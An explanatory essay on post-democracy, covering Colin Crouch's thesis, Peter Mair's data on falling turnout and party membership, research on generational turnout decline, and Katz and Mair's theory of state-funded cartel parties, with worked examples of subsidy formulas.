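# Post-democracy: how formal democratic institutions can outlive popular control

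## What post-democracy means

Post-democracy is the British sociologist Colin Crouch's term for a condition in which a country keeps its elections, parliaments and courts, but a small elite of politicians and business leaders holds the real initiative in politics. Crouch first set out the idea in a Fabian Society pamphlet, *Coping with post-democracy* (2000), and then in a short book published in Italian in 2003 and in English in 2004. The book made a considerable impression in Europe but little in the United States. Farrell (2013), in *Post-Democracy*, recalled an afternoon at the summer school of Italy's Democratic Party when three of the other five academic speakers built their talks on disagreements with Crouch. The term soon spread more widely than the argument behind it. Wagner observed in a British Academy journal that many people accepted the gloomy conclusion without regard to Crouch's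 analysis, and some presumably without knowing of it.

### Crouch's definition

Crouch formed the word by analogy with "post-industrial". He told Mark Carrigan in a 2013 interview that a post-industrial society still makes and uses industrial goods, but the "energy and innovative drive" of the system have gone elsewhere. A post-democratic society likewise keeps using all the institutions of democracy, but they "increasingly become a formal shell".

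In *Postdemokratie revisited*, the German version of his later book on the subject, Crouch uses British election campaigns as an illustration. On the television news, a politician speaks amid a cheering crowd of all ages and backgrounds, who wave party placards that staff handed out shortly before. Occasionally a camera operator disobeys and pulls back to show a handful of supporters huddled in the corner of a large empty warehouse, usually near a motorway. The politician may have travelled a long way but has met hardly any voters.

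Crouch (2020), in *Post-democracy after the crises*, traced post-democracy to two causes. Globalization moved major economic decisions to levels that national democracy cannot reach, and class and religion, by which ordinary people once knew which party was theirs, lost much of their meaning. Crouch did not blame anyone for either development, "even those who gained from it". Mareta, in *Is it post-democracy; or maybe authoritarian neo/liberalism?*, objects that Crouch portrays the state as almost at the mercy of economic elites, when governments themselves deregulated the economy and should be treated as leading actors.

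### The basic terms

Suppose a town falls deep into debt, and national ministers send in commissioners who set its budget for the next five years. The town still elects a council. Candidates campaign, officials count the votes honestly, and the losers accept the result, but the winners debate spending they cannot change.

Popular control is the ability of ordinary citizens to change what government does, through votes, parties, protest or refusal. The residents have lost most of their control over spending, although a large enough protest might still sway the commissioners.

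Congruence is the degree to which policy matches public preferences, whatever caused the match. Responsiveness is the degree to which policy changes when those preferences change. Suppose a town's residents want £2 million a year spent on libraries, and its commissioners happen to budget exactly that, so congruence is perfect. If the residents want £3 million the following year and the commissioners leave the budget unchanged, policy is unresponsive and no longer matches what residents want. A council that raised spending to £2.5 million would have been responsive without achieving congruence. Anyone who looked only at the first year would have concluded that the town was governing itself well.

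Responsiveness is better evidence of control than congruence is, but it does not prove control. If commissioners read the opinion polls and raised the library budget out of goodwill, they would be responsive, but the residents would still have no way to make them do it again. The political scientist G. Bingham Powell (2004) made the same distinction for whole countries, writing that a benevolent dictatorship is not a representative democracy because representation also depends on institutions that reliably connect what citizens want with what policymakers do.

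Elected politicians delegate a decision when they transfer it to a body or system they do not direct day to day. A council that hands its parks to a charitable trust for ten years has delegated. In the indebted town, the delegation happened at the national level, when ministers handed the budget to commissioners. A defender of the arrangement can argue that residents still have control, though less directly, because they help elect the national parliament, which could recall the commissioners. Whether that argument succeeds in a particular case depends on how easily the politicians can take the decision back and whether voters can make them want to.

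### The parabola

Crouch gave the prefix "post-" a fairly exact meaning. In *Postdemokratie revisited* he drew a parabola to show how something appears, gains importance, peaks and declines until it is roughly back where it started. The end still differs from the beginning, because at its height the thing left memories behind and created institutions that outlive it. For industry, one can plot the curve from statistics. Industrial output as a share of national product rose from a very low level, peaked in most Western economies in the 1970s, and has since fallen to about where it stood in the early phase of industrialization, but these societies have not become pre-industrial again.

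Democracy has no such handy statistic, so Crouch measured it against an ideal. In his account, democracy flourishes when most ordinary citizens have adequate opportunities to help set the agenda of public debate, through discussion and their own organizations, and actively use them. He conceded that no society fully meets this ideal. He deliberately made it demanding, because people who lower the ideal to match existing practice congratulate themselves and overlook whatever is weakening democracy.

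Crouch thought countries come closest to the democratic ideal just after democracy arrives or after a great crisis of the state. Many people then take part because they can see that politics affects their lives, the powerful are on the defensive, and political professionals have not yet worked out how to manage the new demands. He dated this "moment of democracy" to the 1930s in the United States and Scandinavia, and to the first years after the Second World War in most of the rest of western Europe. His clearest evidence was the subjects that reached the political agenda: workers' rights, the welfare state, free or heavily subsidized schooling and health care, and redistribution through taxes. Socialists had been pressing for these since the late nineteenth century, and after the war others joined them. How democratic this period really was is open to dispute, as the title of Review of Democracy's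 2021 interview with the historian Martin Conway, *A limited and cautious democracy*, suggests.

The shape of the curve also explains how people can lose so much influence and hardly notice. They still have the institutions and habits from the democratic period, which look much as they did before.

Crouch has always said that Western societies were moving towards post-democracy but had not reached it. In 2016 he told Carrigan, in *Post-democracy, post Brexit*, that most Western countries still had "far too much lively politics" to count as post-democratic. His ten-year review of the thesis was titled *The March Towards Post-Democracy, Ten Years On*. He held that a healthy society needs movements from outside the political class to occasionally force questions onto the agenda that the elite would rather avoid. Crouch (2019), in *Post-Democracy and Populism*, recalled having named three movements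 that could still do this: feminism, environmentalism and xenophobic populism.

Crouch's claim is about direction, so testing it requires comparisons over time, not a single election or lobbying scandal. But he does not say how fast the drift should be, so nearly any event could be made to fit it. His reply to the political theorist Stephen Welch illustrates the problem. Welch argued in *Hyperdemocracy* (2013) that the trouble is too much democracy, as people bring matters into political debate that do not belong there. Crouch answered that the two diagnoses come to the same thing, because politicians who no longer differ over the direction of the country look for differences elsewhere, such as in their personal morals or the best way to teach children to read. He may well be right, but if shrinking and expanding political debate are both symptoms of post-democracy, he needs some other observation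 that could count against his claim.

### The chain of control

In *The Quality of Democracy*, Powell (2004) described how citizens are supposed to control policy as a chain that runs from their preferences through their electoral choices and the selection of policymakers to policymaking. He argued that people can subvert the chain at every stage. His examples include control over information, incoherent party programmes, unrepresentative election results, officials who change party once elected, campaigns that promise one thing and deliver another, rule by decree, and corruption.

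Unlike several of Powell's examples, the mechanisms behind post-democracy mostly do not involve cheating. Dividing the chain into slightly smaller steps helps show where these mechanisms act.

| Link | What should happen | How citizens can lose control while the procedures stay intact |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Citizens work out what they want | Professionals manage opinion; class and religion no longer tell people where they stand |
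| Parties | Parties turn those wishes into rival programmes | Members leave; parties live on state money and limit competition with one another |
| Votes | Voters choose between the programmes | Many stay at home, or find the programmes alike because every party fears the same investors |
| Government | The winners make their programme into law | Treaties, creditors and inherited commitments tie their hands; firms shape the law from inside |
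| Administration | Officials carry out the law under ministers' direction | Central banks, regulators, contractors or automated systems take the decision |
| Outcome | Citizens see the results and judge those responsible | Voters punish or reward an office that keeps the ceremony and no longer decides |

One broken link is enough to cut citizens off from policy, even if the links before it still work. The election in the indebted town was honest, but the chain broke at the fourth link, when the winners took office and found the budget already settled. A break probably weakens the earlier links too, since residents who learn that the council cannot change the budget have less reason to vote, and capable people have less reason to stand. The last link is fragile even in ordinary times. In most areas of government, as *On Policy Responsiveness* points out, people have trouble working out who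 is responsible for the conditions they see, and the more trouble they have, the less reason policymakers have to act.

The table does not cover one further possibility. Rulers have put up with the whole chain partly because they needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. If rulers came to need citizens less, they would have less reason to maintain any of the links.

Some theorists reply that the chain is no longer the main route, so its decay matters less than Crouch supposes. Kursar (2012), in *Democracy as the Rule of Nobody!*, discusses two of them. The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon sees citizens exercising a "counter-democracy" between elections, as they watch politicians, obstruct their plans and judge them publicly. The Australian theorist John Keane writes of "monitory democracy", in which watchdogs, citizens' juries and advisory bodies constantly scrutinise those in power.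 They are partly right, since protest and refusal do belong to popular control, but both accounts are mainly about stopping and exposing things. In the town, a vigilant residents' association might catch the commissioners wasting money but still could not get the £3 million for the libraries. Kursar also worries that experts, and whoever can pay for them, come to control this sort of politics. Crouch made a similar point in 2014, when he told Stuart Brown that campaigns aimed directly at misbehaving firms were a healthy development for civil society but no substitute for democracy.

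### Dictatorship, backsliding and the minimal view

Post-democracy hollows out democratic institutions without making them fake. Parties still contest elections in earnest, and a government that loses leaves office. Farrell, summarizing Crouch, says that people in the West do not live in non-democratic states. The novelist Charlie Stross misses this distinction in a passage that Farrell quotes, where he credits today's elections with "as much actual choice as a Stalinist one-party state". The means of rule differ as well. An essay digested in The Political Quarterly contrasts twentieth-century totalitarian rule with a democratic politics that works more indirectly, by influencing people's minds. Crouch himself blurred the distinction in a 2019 article, where he called Vladimir Putin post-democratic because Putin uses the formal institutions of democracy while making sure that they are void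 of content. Putin's rule fits Crouch's own definition poorly, since that definition requires institutions that still function and a government that voters can peacefully remove.

Post-democracy also differs from democratic backsliding, in which those in office openly damage elections, courts or civil liberties. Jörke (2025), in *Exhausted democracy*, cites the American monitoring group Freedom House, which counts nineteen years of democratic decline and reports that elected leaders increasingly attack the media, the courts and anti-corruption authorities. Unlike these attacks, hollowing usually has no identifiable culprit or date, and it can happen under governments that respect every court ruling. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments used executive power to restrict movement and got parliaments to give up much of their scrutiny. Crouch was reluctant to call even this post-democracy,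 because he had coined the term for subtler things than the direct disempowerment of parliaments.

Jörke thinks slow erosion is the more serious condition, and he dislikes calling it a "crisis" because a crisis passes. One condition can also prepare the way for the other. According to Crouch, central and eastern Europe had all the formal institutions of democracy after 1990, but its small, short-lived parties never took root. Viktor Orbán in Hungary, he says, was the first leader to see that nationalism could supply the missing bond with a mass public. In 2003 Crouch had taken the constitutional order for granted, and by 2020 he counted this among his mistakes.

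The deepest challenge comes from people who deny that popular control ever existed. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter attacked what he called the classical doctrine, which he summed up in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy* as an arrangement that "realizes the common good by making the people itself decide issues". He argued that voters instead choose who will govern, and the people they choose decide the issues. Democracy, in his view, is the arrangement in which individuals win the power to decide by competing for votes. By that definition, a country with fierce, fair elections and an indifferent public is a democracy in good working order, and Crouch is mourning the loss of something that existed only in textbooks.

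Crouch in effect answers that democracy could never decline if it were defined as whatever exists. That is a reason to want a richer standard, but it does not show that any society ever met one. Even Schumpeter's definition, which asks only for competition between elites, requires that the winners acquire *the power to decide*. If creditors have already settled the budget and a central bank sets interest rates, the candidates are competing for less than that, and supporters of the minimal view have cause to object. Their view answers complaints about passive voters and stage-managed debate, but not the complaint that elected governments have too little left to decide.

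### Rancière's earlier use

The French philosopher Jacques Rancière used the word before Crouch did, in *La Mésentente* (1995), but meant something else by it. Kursar quotes his phrase "a democracy after demos", the demos being the people as a political force. Rancière was describing government by consensus, not a historical stage that follows representative democracy. Under this kind of government, individuals and groups accept that only so much is possible and bargain for the best share of it, because they prefer a deal to a conflict. The dispute over who counts in the first place disappears.

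Rancière has a very different idea of democracy, which he sees as an event rather than a set of institutions. It happens when people with no recognized title to rule act as though they had one, and upset the settled distribution of places and roles that he calls "police". A mass party of 1950 that bargained with employers over wages and pensions is therefore near the top of Crouch's curve, but Rancière could classify it as consensus. The two are closest when Crouch praises movements that enter politics uninvited, but they disagree about what should follow. Crouch wants the newcomers to build lasting parties and programmes, while Rancière thinks a movement that has settled into its allotted place no longer does what made it democratic.

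## Voters and members leave party politics

Crouch wants protest movements to become lasting parties, but people in western Europe have been leaving existing parties for decades. The Irish political scientist Peter Mair based his account of democratic decline on this trend. He set it out in a 2006 article, which appeared in Spanish as *¿Gobernar el vacío?*, and developed it in *Ruling the Void* (2013), which a friend put together after Mair died in 2011.

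Parties used to be where citizens met their political leaders, but Mair described both sides withdrawing. Citizens have retreated into private life or into groups with narrower purposes, while party leaders have retreated into the institutions of the state. Mair's "void" is the space left between them. He thought hostility towards politicians mattered less than indifference, since someone who hates politicians at least believes that they make a difference.

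Reviewing Mair's book in New Left Review, the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck complained that Mair never worked out whether the withdrawal of citizens caused that of leaders, or the reverse. If citizens left first, for their own reasons, leaders were adapting to the loss. But if governments had already lost the power to offer anything worth voting for, citizens were responding sensibly, and their absence is a symptom of that loss of power.

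### Four measures of withdrawal

Mair found that average turnout in western Europe hardly moved between the 1950s and the 1980s, going from 84.3% to 81.7%, then dropped to 77.6% in the 1990s. Because a four-point fall looks modest, he also counted how many of the lowest turnouts were recent, as climate researchers do with the hottest years on record. He took the three lowest turnouts in each of fifteen countries between 1950 and 2003. Of these 45 elections, 34 had taken place since 1990, in about a quarter of the period. Denmark and Sweden were the clear exceptions, with their lows in the 1950s.

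Volatility is the share of the vote that moves between parties from one election to the next. It is half the sum of every party's gain or loss in percentage points, because each point that one party gains is a point that another has lost. In Britain in 2024, the Conservatives fell from 43.6% to 23.7%, and Reform UK rose to 14.3% from the 2.0% it had won as the Brexit Party. Including smaller shifts, volatility was about 21 points. The western European average in the 1990s was 12.6, and Mair noted that the average had not passed 10 in any earlier post-war decade.

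Volatility, which Mair read as a sign of fading commitment, is the least convincing of his four measures. A voter who drops a party for breaking its promises is doing what popular control requires. If nobody ever switched parties, volatility would be zero and governments would have little to fear from elections.

Party identification is a voter's sense of belonging to a particular party. Mair relied on a survey collection by Russell Dalton and Martin Wattenberg, who found that over two decades the share of voters with any party identification had fallen in 17 of 19 countries, and the share with a strong one had fallen in all 19. In the British Election Study, more than two in five voters called themselves very strong supporters of a party in 1964, and about one in ten did in 2005. Voters also decide later in the campaign, and in every country with data they increasingly vote for different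 parties at different levels of government.

Party membership has fallen furthest. In the ten European democracies with figures for 1960, parties enrolled about 14% of the electorate. By about 2008, the average across 27 countries was 4.7%, according to *Going, going, . . . gone?* (van Biezen, Mair and Poguntke, 2012). Those averages cover different countries, but parties in the thirteen long-established democracies had also lost nearly half their members since 1980. British parties lost 68% of their members, Norwegian parties 63% and French parties 53%. Parties in Spain and Greece gained members, starting from very low numbers after their dictatorships ended. Parties report these figures themselves and have reasons to exaggerate, but the researchers found that the figures closely matched a 2008 survey that had asked people directly.

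The people who remain party members tend to be older, richer and better educated than other citizens, and are more often male. In a Danish study, six out of seven members were inactive. Van Biezen and colleagues suggest that members may now belong less to civil society than to "the outer ring of an extended political class". If they are right, membership totals understate the public's withdrawal from parties, because some remaining members are closer to the leaders than to the public.

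The Belgian political scientist Emilie Van Haute cautions in *Party membership in Europe* that most studies start in 1945, when membership was exceptionally high, and that large membership parties had been rare before the war. Crouch could accept this, since his parabola includes a return to the starting level. Parties also keep better records now, so part of the decline may come from removing names that should have come off the lists long ago. The losses are also uneven. Between 1990 and 2010 the British Conservatives lost 84% of their members, while Green parties grew a little. Kölln, in an article also called *Party membership in Europe*, likewise warns that national totals hide major differences between parties.

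More recent figures show little sign of a general recovery. Van Haute reports that in 2017 and 2018 the average social democratic party enrolled 0.61% of its country's electorate, compared with 0.32% for the average radical-right party and 0.10% for the average Green party. In their edited collection *Party Membership in Contemporary Europe*, Hefele and Muzergues (2026) put total membership in central and eastern Europe at around 1% to 3% of the population. Membership looks much higher in the western Balkans, but joining a party there is often a way to get a job or a public service. Membership of that kind gives the party power over citizens, which is the reverse of popular control.

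### Why turnout fell

Mair's figures fit the idea that people stop voting because elections no longer decide much. Kostelka and Blais tested that idea against other explanations in *The Generational and Institutional Sources of the Global Decline in Voter Turnout* (2021), using data on 1,421 national elections held in democracies between 1945 and 2017. Average turnout fell from over 77% of registered voters in the late 1960s to 67% after 2010. It fell about as much in countries that had held elections continuously since the 1940s, so the arrival of new democracies with low turnout does not explain the drop. To find out which people were voting less, they also used 314,071 responses from post-election surveys.

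Their main explanation is generational. They argue that people who grow up in an affluent society defer less to authority and are less likely to think of voting as a duty. For each country, they found the year in which output per head reached Britain's 1960 level, about $12,000 in 2011 dollars, and compared people born before and after that year. In the international surveys, after allowing for age, those born later were nearly six percentage points less likely to vote. The gap shrank when the researchers moved the threshold up or down, which suggests that the original threshold was roughly right.

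The other explanation is that countries now hold more kinds of election. A French citizen could vote about three times in the three years before the 1978 legislative election, and nine times in the three years before the 2017 one. Some voters feel they have done their duty after voting once, and party volunteers have to spread their effort over more elections.

Kostelka and Blais estimated how much each factor contributed to the decline in turnout. They took eighteen countries that had held democratic elections in both the 1960s and the 2010s, where turnout had fallen by eight points, and calculated what it would have been in the 2010s if each factor had stayed at its 1960s level. They produced two estimates. The lower one allows for unexplained differences between decades, which may absorb some of the factors' real effect. The higher one does not, so it may attribute to the factors changes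 that merely happened at the same time.

| Cause of the eight-point fall | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Generational change | 2.9 points (36%) | 4.5 points (56%) |
| More elective institutions | 1.4 points (18%) | 1.7 points (21%) |
| Changes in party competition | 0.5 points (6%) | 1.0 point (13%) |
| Unexplained | 3.2 points (40%) | 0.8 points (10%) |

Kostelka and Blais gave only the higher figures, 56% and 21%, when they summarized the work for a general audience in The Conversation.

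They also tested explanations closer to Crouch's. Neither economic globalization, measured by flows of foreign investment, nor the distance between parties on the left-right scale had a detectable effect on turnout. Greater income inequality went with lower turnout, but the estimate was too imprecise to establish or rule out an effect. A rise of 0.05 in the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, went with about 1.2 percentage points less turnout, with a margin of error from a loss of three points to a slight gain.

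These results count against the view that people abstain because elections no longer decide anything. Pensioners and thirty-year-olds live under the same central bank and trade treaties, so if weak governments were driving voters away, turnout should have fallen in both groups at about the same time, and fastest where globalization had gone furthest. Foreign investment is a crude measure of how much freedom a government has lost, since a country can attract very little of it and still owe its creditors a great deal. The finding about party positions is harder to explain away, because turnout should have dropped as parties became more alike if that view were right. However, Kostelka and Blais cite several earlier studies that did find lower turnout where economies were more open or parties closer together.

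Crouch and Mair's defenders can reply that a loss of popular control would show up as a gap between generations, which is what Kostelka and Blais found. Most people settle into voting or not voting by their late twenties. Someone who started in 1950, when elections were building welfare states, may therefore keep voting long after elections have come to matter less, while someone who came of age in 1995 never starts. In earlier research on established democracies, Blais and Daniel Rubenson had found that people born after 1960 voted less than their elders. The difference disappeared once they accounted for the sense that voting is a duty and for external efficacy, the belief that government responds to people like oneself.

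The dates fit this reply better in some countries than in others. In Britain, the less dutiful generations begin with people born around 1960, who first voted in the late 1970s or later. In the United States, they begin with people born in 1941, who turned 21 in 1962, before most of the changes that Crouch and Mair describe. To settle the matter, researchers would have to separate the two attitudes, because a weaker sense of duty fits the story about affluence, whereas greater doubt that government listens could simply be justified.

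### Whom parties court

Poorer people are more likely to abstain. In the international surveys that Kostelka and Blais used, the odds of voting were nearly twice as high for someone in the richest fifth of the population as for an otherwise similar person in the poorest fifth. In European democracies, turnout has fallen most among the less educated.

Parties have a reason to favor groups that vote more. Suppose a constituency has 10,000 renters and 10,000 homeowners, and 80% of each group votes. A party that wins over one in ten voters in either group gains 800 votes. If turnout among renters drops to 40%, winning over one in ten of those who still vote gains only 400, so a party that can afford only one expensive promise will make it to the homeowners. The renters then have even less reason to vote, although their rights have not changed.

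A party could instead try to win over the renters who don't vote and whom its rivals have overlooked, as protest parties sometimes do. But finding and persuading people who rarely vote is slow work, and parties used to rely on local members to do it. Kostelka and Blais cite research that links low turnout to biased policy and less responsive government.

Parties have this incentive regardless of why the renters did not vote, so abstention can still be a cause of lost popular control, even though the generational findings weaken the case that it is a symptom.

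### High turnout without members

Several recent elections do not seem to fit a pattern of voter withdrawal. In Germany, turnout reached 82.5% in February 2025, up from 71% in 2009 and the highest since reunification. About half of eligible voters took part in the American midterm elections of 2018, compared with 37% four years earlier. Turnout in the 2020 presidential election was the highest in 120 years, and it remained high in 2024, at about 64%. In Britain, however, turnout fell from 67% in 2019 to about 60% in 2024, and Labour won a large parliamentary majority with the votes of roughly one registered elector in five.

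Generations replace one another too slowly to produce swings like these, since most of the Americans who could vote in 2018 could also have voted in 2014. Kostelka and Blais acknowledge that younger generations do turn out when politics is polarized and the stakes seem high. In Britain, by contrast, the polls had made a Labour victory look certain for months. A few elections cannot settle the cause, but they suggest that many abstainers still pay attention and will vote if they think the result matters. This partly supports the reply about efficacy and counts against Mair's claim of settled indifference.

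The Belgian historian Anton Jäger accepts that political excitement has returned. He calls the present condition "hyperpolitics", in which people argue about politics constantly and sometimes march in enormous numbers, but few join lasting organizations. One of his examples is the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, which brought millions of Americans onto the streets but left little permanent organization behind. Stir to Action's review of *Ruling the Void* similarly describes hyperpolitics as less effective than the popular politics of the past.

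A march can stop a government from doing something this month, but an organization with dues, branches and elected officers can come back next month with the same demand, bargain over the details and punish leaders who concede too easily. It can also choose the candidates. Streeck points out that online causes lack this staying power because people can drop out of them without consequence, often without anyone knowing who they were. In the chain of control, hyperpolitics may restore the link at which people vote, but it does little for the earlier link, at which parties turn citizens' wishes into rival programmes.

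Jäger's account leaves out some exceptions. Van Haute reports that membership of right-wing populist parties has been growing, enough that some researchers call them the new mass parties. Germany's Left Party roughly doubled its membership in the months around the 2025 election, to more than 100,000. That was still only about 0.2% of the German electorate, so Jäger is right about scale. Supporters and online followers do less of the hard campaign work than members, and parties that lose members hire more staff and depend more on state money.

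## Parties come to depend on the state

A party that loses members has to replace their dues and unpaid work. Most parties in western Europe turned to public money. Mair and the American political scientist Richard Katz noticed the change while leading a large team that collected data on how European parties had organized themselves from about 1960 to 1990. Katz and Mair (1995), in *Changing Models of Party Organization and Party Democracy*, argued that parties were moving out of society and into the state, whereas much of the literature at the time described them as in decline. They called the new type the cartel party, which lives on state resources and works with its rivals to limit competition in order to survive. The article had almost 4,000 citations by late 2018, according to Andeweg (2019), in *Peter Mair on representative democracy*.

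### Four kinds of party

Katz and Mair divided the history of parties into four stages. Each kind of party provoked the next, but older kinds persisted alongside newer ones, and no real party matched any of the four exactly.

In the nineteenth century, when few people could vote, politicians and the voters who mattered to them often came from the same families and social circles. The *cadre party* was little more than a committee of such people, who belonged to both society and the state. Candidates relied on personal contacts and local standing to fund their campaigns. In elections, voters consented to be governed by trustees, who then used their own judgment about the national interest.

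People shut out of this arrangement, mainly workers, built the *mass party*, which Katz and Mair dated to roughly 1880 to 1960. It belonged to one section of society and linked that section to the state. Its supporters were numerous but not wealthy, so it relied on many small subscriptions and printed its own newspapers. Few voters changed sides, so campaigning mostly meant getting the party's own supporters to the polls. The winners of an election were expected to carry out a programme that party members had helped to write. The chain of control assumes parties of this kind, although even in the 1950s only a few fully matched the description.

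Mass parties weakened partly because they had achieved their aims. Once workers had the vote, and the state provided the schooling and welfare that parties had once organized, supporters had less reason to stick together. Conservative parties had meanwhile copied the mass party's branches and congresses but kept their members of parliament in charge. They appealed to every class, because farmers and industrialists alone would never make a majority. Socialist leaders who had enjoyed being in office began to seek votes from every class too. The political scientist Otto Kirchheimer named the result the *catch-all party*. It acts as a broker between society and the state, takes money from a wide range of contributors, and competes for time on television channels it does not own. Voters choose between teams of leaders, whom they judge on their record. Katz and Mair pointed out that brokers charge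 commission, and that a party able to manipulate the state for its clients can also do so for its own benefit.

The *cartel party*, which Katz and Mair dated from about 1970, has become part of the state. State subsidies are its main income, and professionals run its campaigns. At elections, voters choose from a fixed set of parties, and those in power learn how satisfied the public is, much as they would from a survey.

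Members of a cartel party may gain formal rights, such as a postal vote in leadership elections, that make the party appear more democratic. But they exercise these rights individually, at home, and the leader can appeal to them directly, bypassing the branch activists who might have organized resistance.

### How a cartel forms

As parties lost members and campaigns became more expensive, politicians passed laws that gave their parties public money and access to broadcasting. Losing an election then became more dangerous, because a party that depended on the benefits of office might not survive a defeat, whereas a mass party could still rely on its members and their dues.

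Parties removed the danger of losing elections by giving state money to the losers too. Ireland and Britain give opposition parties more than governing ones, since ministers can already use government resources. Katz and Mair saw that this gave rival parties a reason to cooperate, because they can all survive together even though only one policy can win at a time. Politicians who expect long careers also come to regard their opponents as colleagues with the same worries about job security. They compete less fiercely, and increasingly over who would manage the country better.

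Fear of losing office was supposed to keep politicians responsive. If defeat harms them less, they have less reason to do what voters want. If the parties also agree about most things, dissatisfied voters can replace the ministers but change little else. Katz and Mair even said that elections had become a "dignified" part of the constitution, a term the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot used for institutions that win reverence but do not govern.

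Their examples of rivals sharing power included the main Italian parties, which divided up public appointments and sometimes gave a share to the Communists, who were officially in opposition. In Switzerland, the four largest parties shared the seats in the government and took turns at the presidency. The Swiss case suggests that parties can start sharing power without subsidies. They agreed on their division of seats in 1959, before the cartel party is supposed to have emerged, and the Swiss federation still gives party organizations almost no direct funding.

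### How a subsidy formula works

Suppose a state divides £10 million a year among parties in proportion to their votes at the last election. It can set the minimum share of the vote needed to qualify at 5% or at 1%.

| Party | Share of the vote | Yearly payment, 5% threshold | Yearly payment, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reds | 40% | £4.2 million | £4.0 million |
| Blues | 35% | £3.6 million | £3.5 million |
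| Yellows | 21% | £2.2 million | £2.1 million |
| Newcomers | 4% | nothing | £0.4 million |

The Newcomers' share goes to their rivals under the higher threshold. The lower threshold gives the Newcomers enough to employ eight organizers at £50,000 each, which could matter a great deal to a party with no other staff.

Both versions favor parties that did well at the last election. Suppose that three years later the Newcomers have risen to 20% in the polls and the Reds have fallen to 28%. Until the next election resets the shares, the Reds still receive ten times as much money as the Newcomers under the 1% rule, and the Newcomers still receive nothing under the 5% rule. The formula also protects the Reds' income if they lose. If their vote drops to 30% and they leave office, their payment under the 1% rule falls only to £3 million.

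In Germany, a party needs 5% of the vote to be sure of seats in the federal parliament, but only 0.5% to qualify for public funding. The Alternative for Germany (AfD), founded in early 2013, won 4.7% that September. It got no seats but qualified for funding, and by 2025 it was the second-largest party. The established parties had set the funding threshold at 2.5%, and lowered it after the Constitutional Court ruled against them in 1968.

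A later German dispute fits the idea of a cartel better. In 2018 the governing parties raised the yearly limit on party funding from €165 million to €190 million. Members of parliament from the Greens, the Free Democrats and the Left challenged the increase in court, and the court struck it down in January 2023. By then the Greens and Free Democrats were in government, and later that year they joined the Social Democrats and Christian Democrats in passing a law that restored most of the increase.

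Public funding still has a respectable defence. Katz (2016), in *The cartel party, consensus democracy and democracy without politics*, observed that the same payments can be seen as a way to limit the power of special interests and give the opposition a fair chance, or as leaders of all parties feeding together "at the public trough". The vote thresholds for funding help to distinguish the two, since parties that wanted fair competition would have no reason to withhold money from a party with 4% of the vote.

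### Whether subsidies keep newcomers out

Parties differ widely in how much they depend on the state. Public money makes up roughly two thirds of party income in Norway and more than three quarters in Spain. Germany's large parties get about a third of their income this way, and the law forbids the state to give a party more than it raises for itself. Britain has no general subsidy, only help for opposition parties in parliament and £2 million a year in grants for developing policy.

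Katz and Mair had expected cartels to be strongest in Austria, Denmark, Germany, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and weakest in countries like Britain. Norway and Britain fit this expectation, but German parties depend less on the state than it suggests, and parties in Spain, which was not on the list, are among the most dependent.

Spain is therefore a good test of whether dependence on the state protects old parties. Its two largest parties together won 84% of the vote in 2008 and 51% in December 2015. Podemos, founded less than two years before that election, took 21%, after paying for its campaigns largely with small donations and loans from supporters. Two broader comparisons, Jon Pierre, Lars Svåsand and Anders Widfeldt's *State subsidies to political parties* (2000) and Susan Scarrow's *Party subsidies and the freezing of party competition* (2006), also found little evidence that subsidies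 had frozen party systems.

Martin and Krouwel argue in *Wither the party cartel?* for a stricter test, under which a party system is cartelized only if the parties' collusion controls election outcomes, as a cartel of firms controls a market. They accept that parties may often intend to collude, and that many have the features Katz and Mair described. But they find almost no evidence of a successful and stable cartel in western Europe, where the old parties of the centre-left and centre-right have lost votes and had to share office with a wide range of newcomers.

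### Why rivals would hold back

Kitschelt (2000), in *Citizens, politicians, and party cartellization*, argued that such cartels could not last anyway, because the parties in them face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement that would benefit both. Suppose the Reds and Blues know that voters want higher pensions, and neither wants to pay for them. If both keep quiet, each has an even chance of winning. If only the Reds promise higher pensions, they win. If both promise, the chances are even again, but the winner has to find the money. As long as each party cares more about winning than about the cost, it does better by making the promise, whatever the other does.

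In Katz and Mair's account, however, politicians expect to deal with one another for decades, and a party that stops cooperating this year can expect its rivals to do the same next time. A footnote in their 1995 article describes what happens when that expectation fails. In the early 1990s, the Conservatives seemed certain to keep beating Labour in British elections. They became less willing to share appointments with Labour, and Labour became more open to proportional representation, which would have ended the two-party monopoly.

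The dilemma is a bigger problem for an agreement to keep quiet about an issue than for one to share money. Any party can make pensions an issue at any time during a campaign, and if the established parties all hold back, an outsider can still do so. A subsidy law binds every party once parliament has passed it, so no party can cheat on it alone. Cartels over funding should therefore last much longer than cartels over policy, which is roughly what happened in Germany.

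*The Cartel Party Thesis* (2009) restated Katz and Mair's argument part by part and clarified what they meant by collusion. In their account, party leaders can collude without meeting to conspire, just as two petrol stations on the same road can keep their prices level without meeting. The paper also gave more weight to limits on policy that all governing parties share, which Katz had explored with the political economist Mark Blyth in 2005. If investors or treaty partners would punish any government that spent freely, a party gains less by promising to spend, because it could not keep the promise. The parties can then lower voters' expectations, hand decisions such as interest rates to outside bodies, and compete on competence.

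This version deals better with the prisoner's dilemma, but the more Katz and Mair relied on outside limits, the less they needed a cartel to explain why parties converge. Kitschelt had also argued that parties converge for reasons outside their competition with one another. Equality by Lot's *The cartelization thesis* (2019), a blog post, objects that equally rich states provide very different levels of welfare, so the limits cannot be as tight as politicians suggest. If that is right, collusion could still be part of the explanation, since parties that all plead necessity are keeping a real choice off the agenda. Katz allowed for this in 2016, when he wrote that leaders may be obeying something "sold as reality".

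The Dutch political scientist Ruud Koole objected on more technical grounds that a cartel is a relationship between parties and not a kind of party. Katz and Mair replied in *Cadre, Catch-All or Cartel* (1996) that taking part in a cartel changes a party's character enough to create a distinct type.

### Governing and representing

Katz and Mair said that the cartel party governs but no longer represents. *Cartelization versus representation?* argues that this contrast rests on an untenable view of representation, and that the real question is when and how such a party represents people. For example, a party funded entirely by the state could still raise pensions because pensioners demanded it.

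Katz partly answered this in a 2016 article, although his target was the theory of consensus democracy. Like Powell, he denied that a benevolent dictator represents the public, and he said the same of independent central bankers, whom voters can neither direct nor remove. State funding does not determine whether voters can direct or remove a party's leaders.

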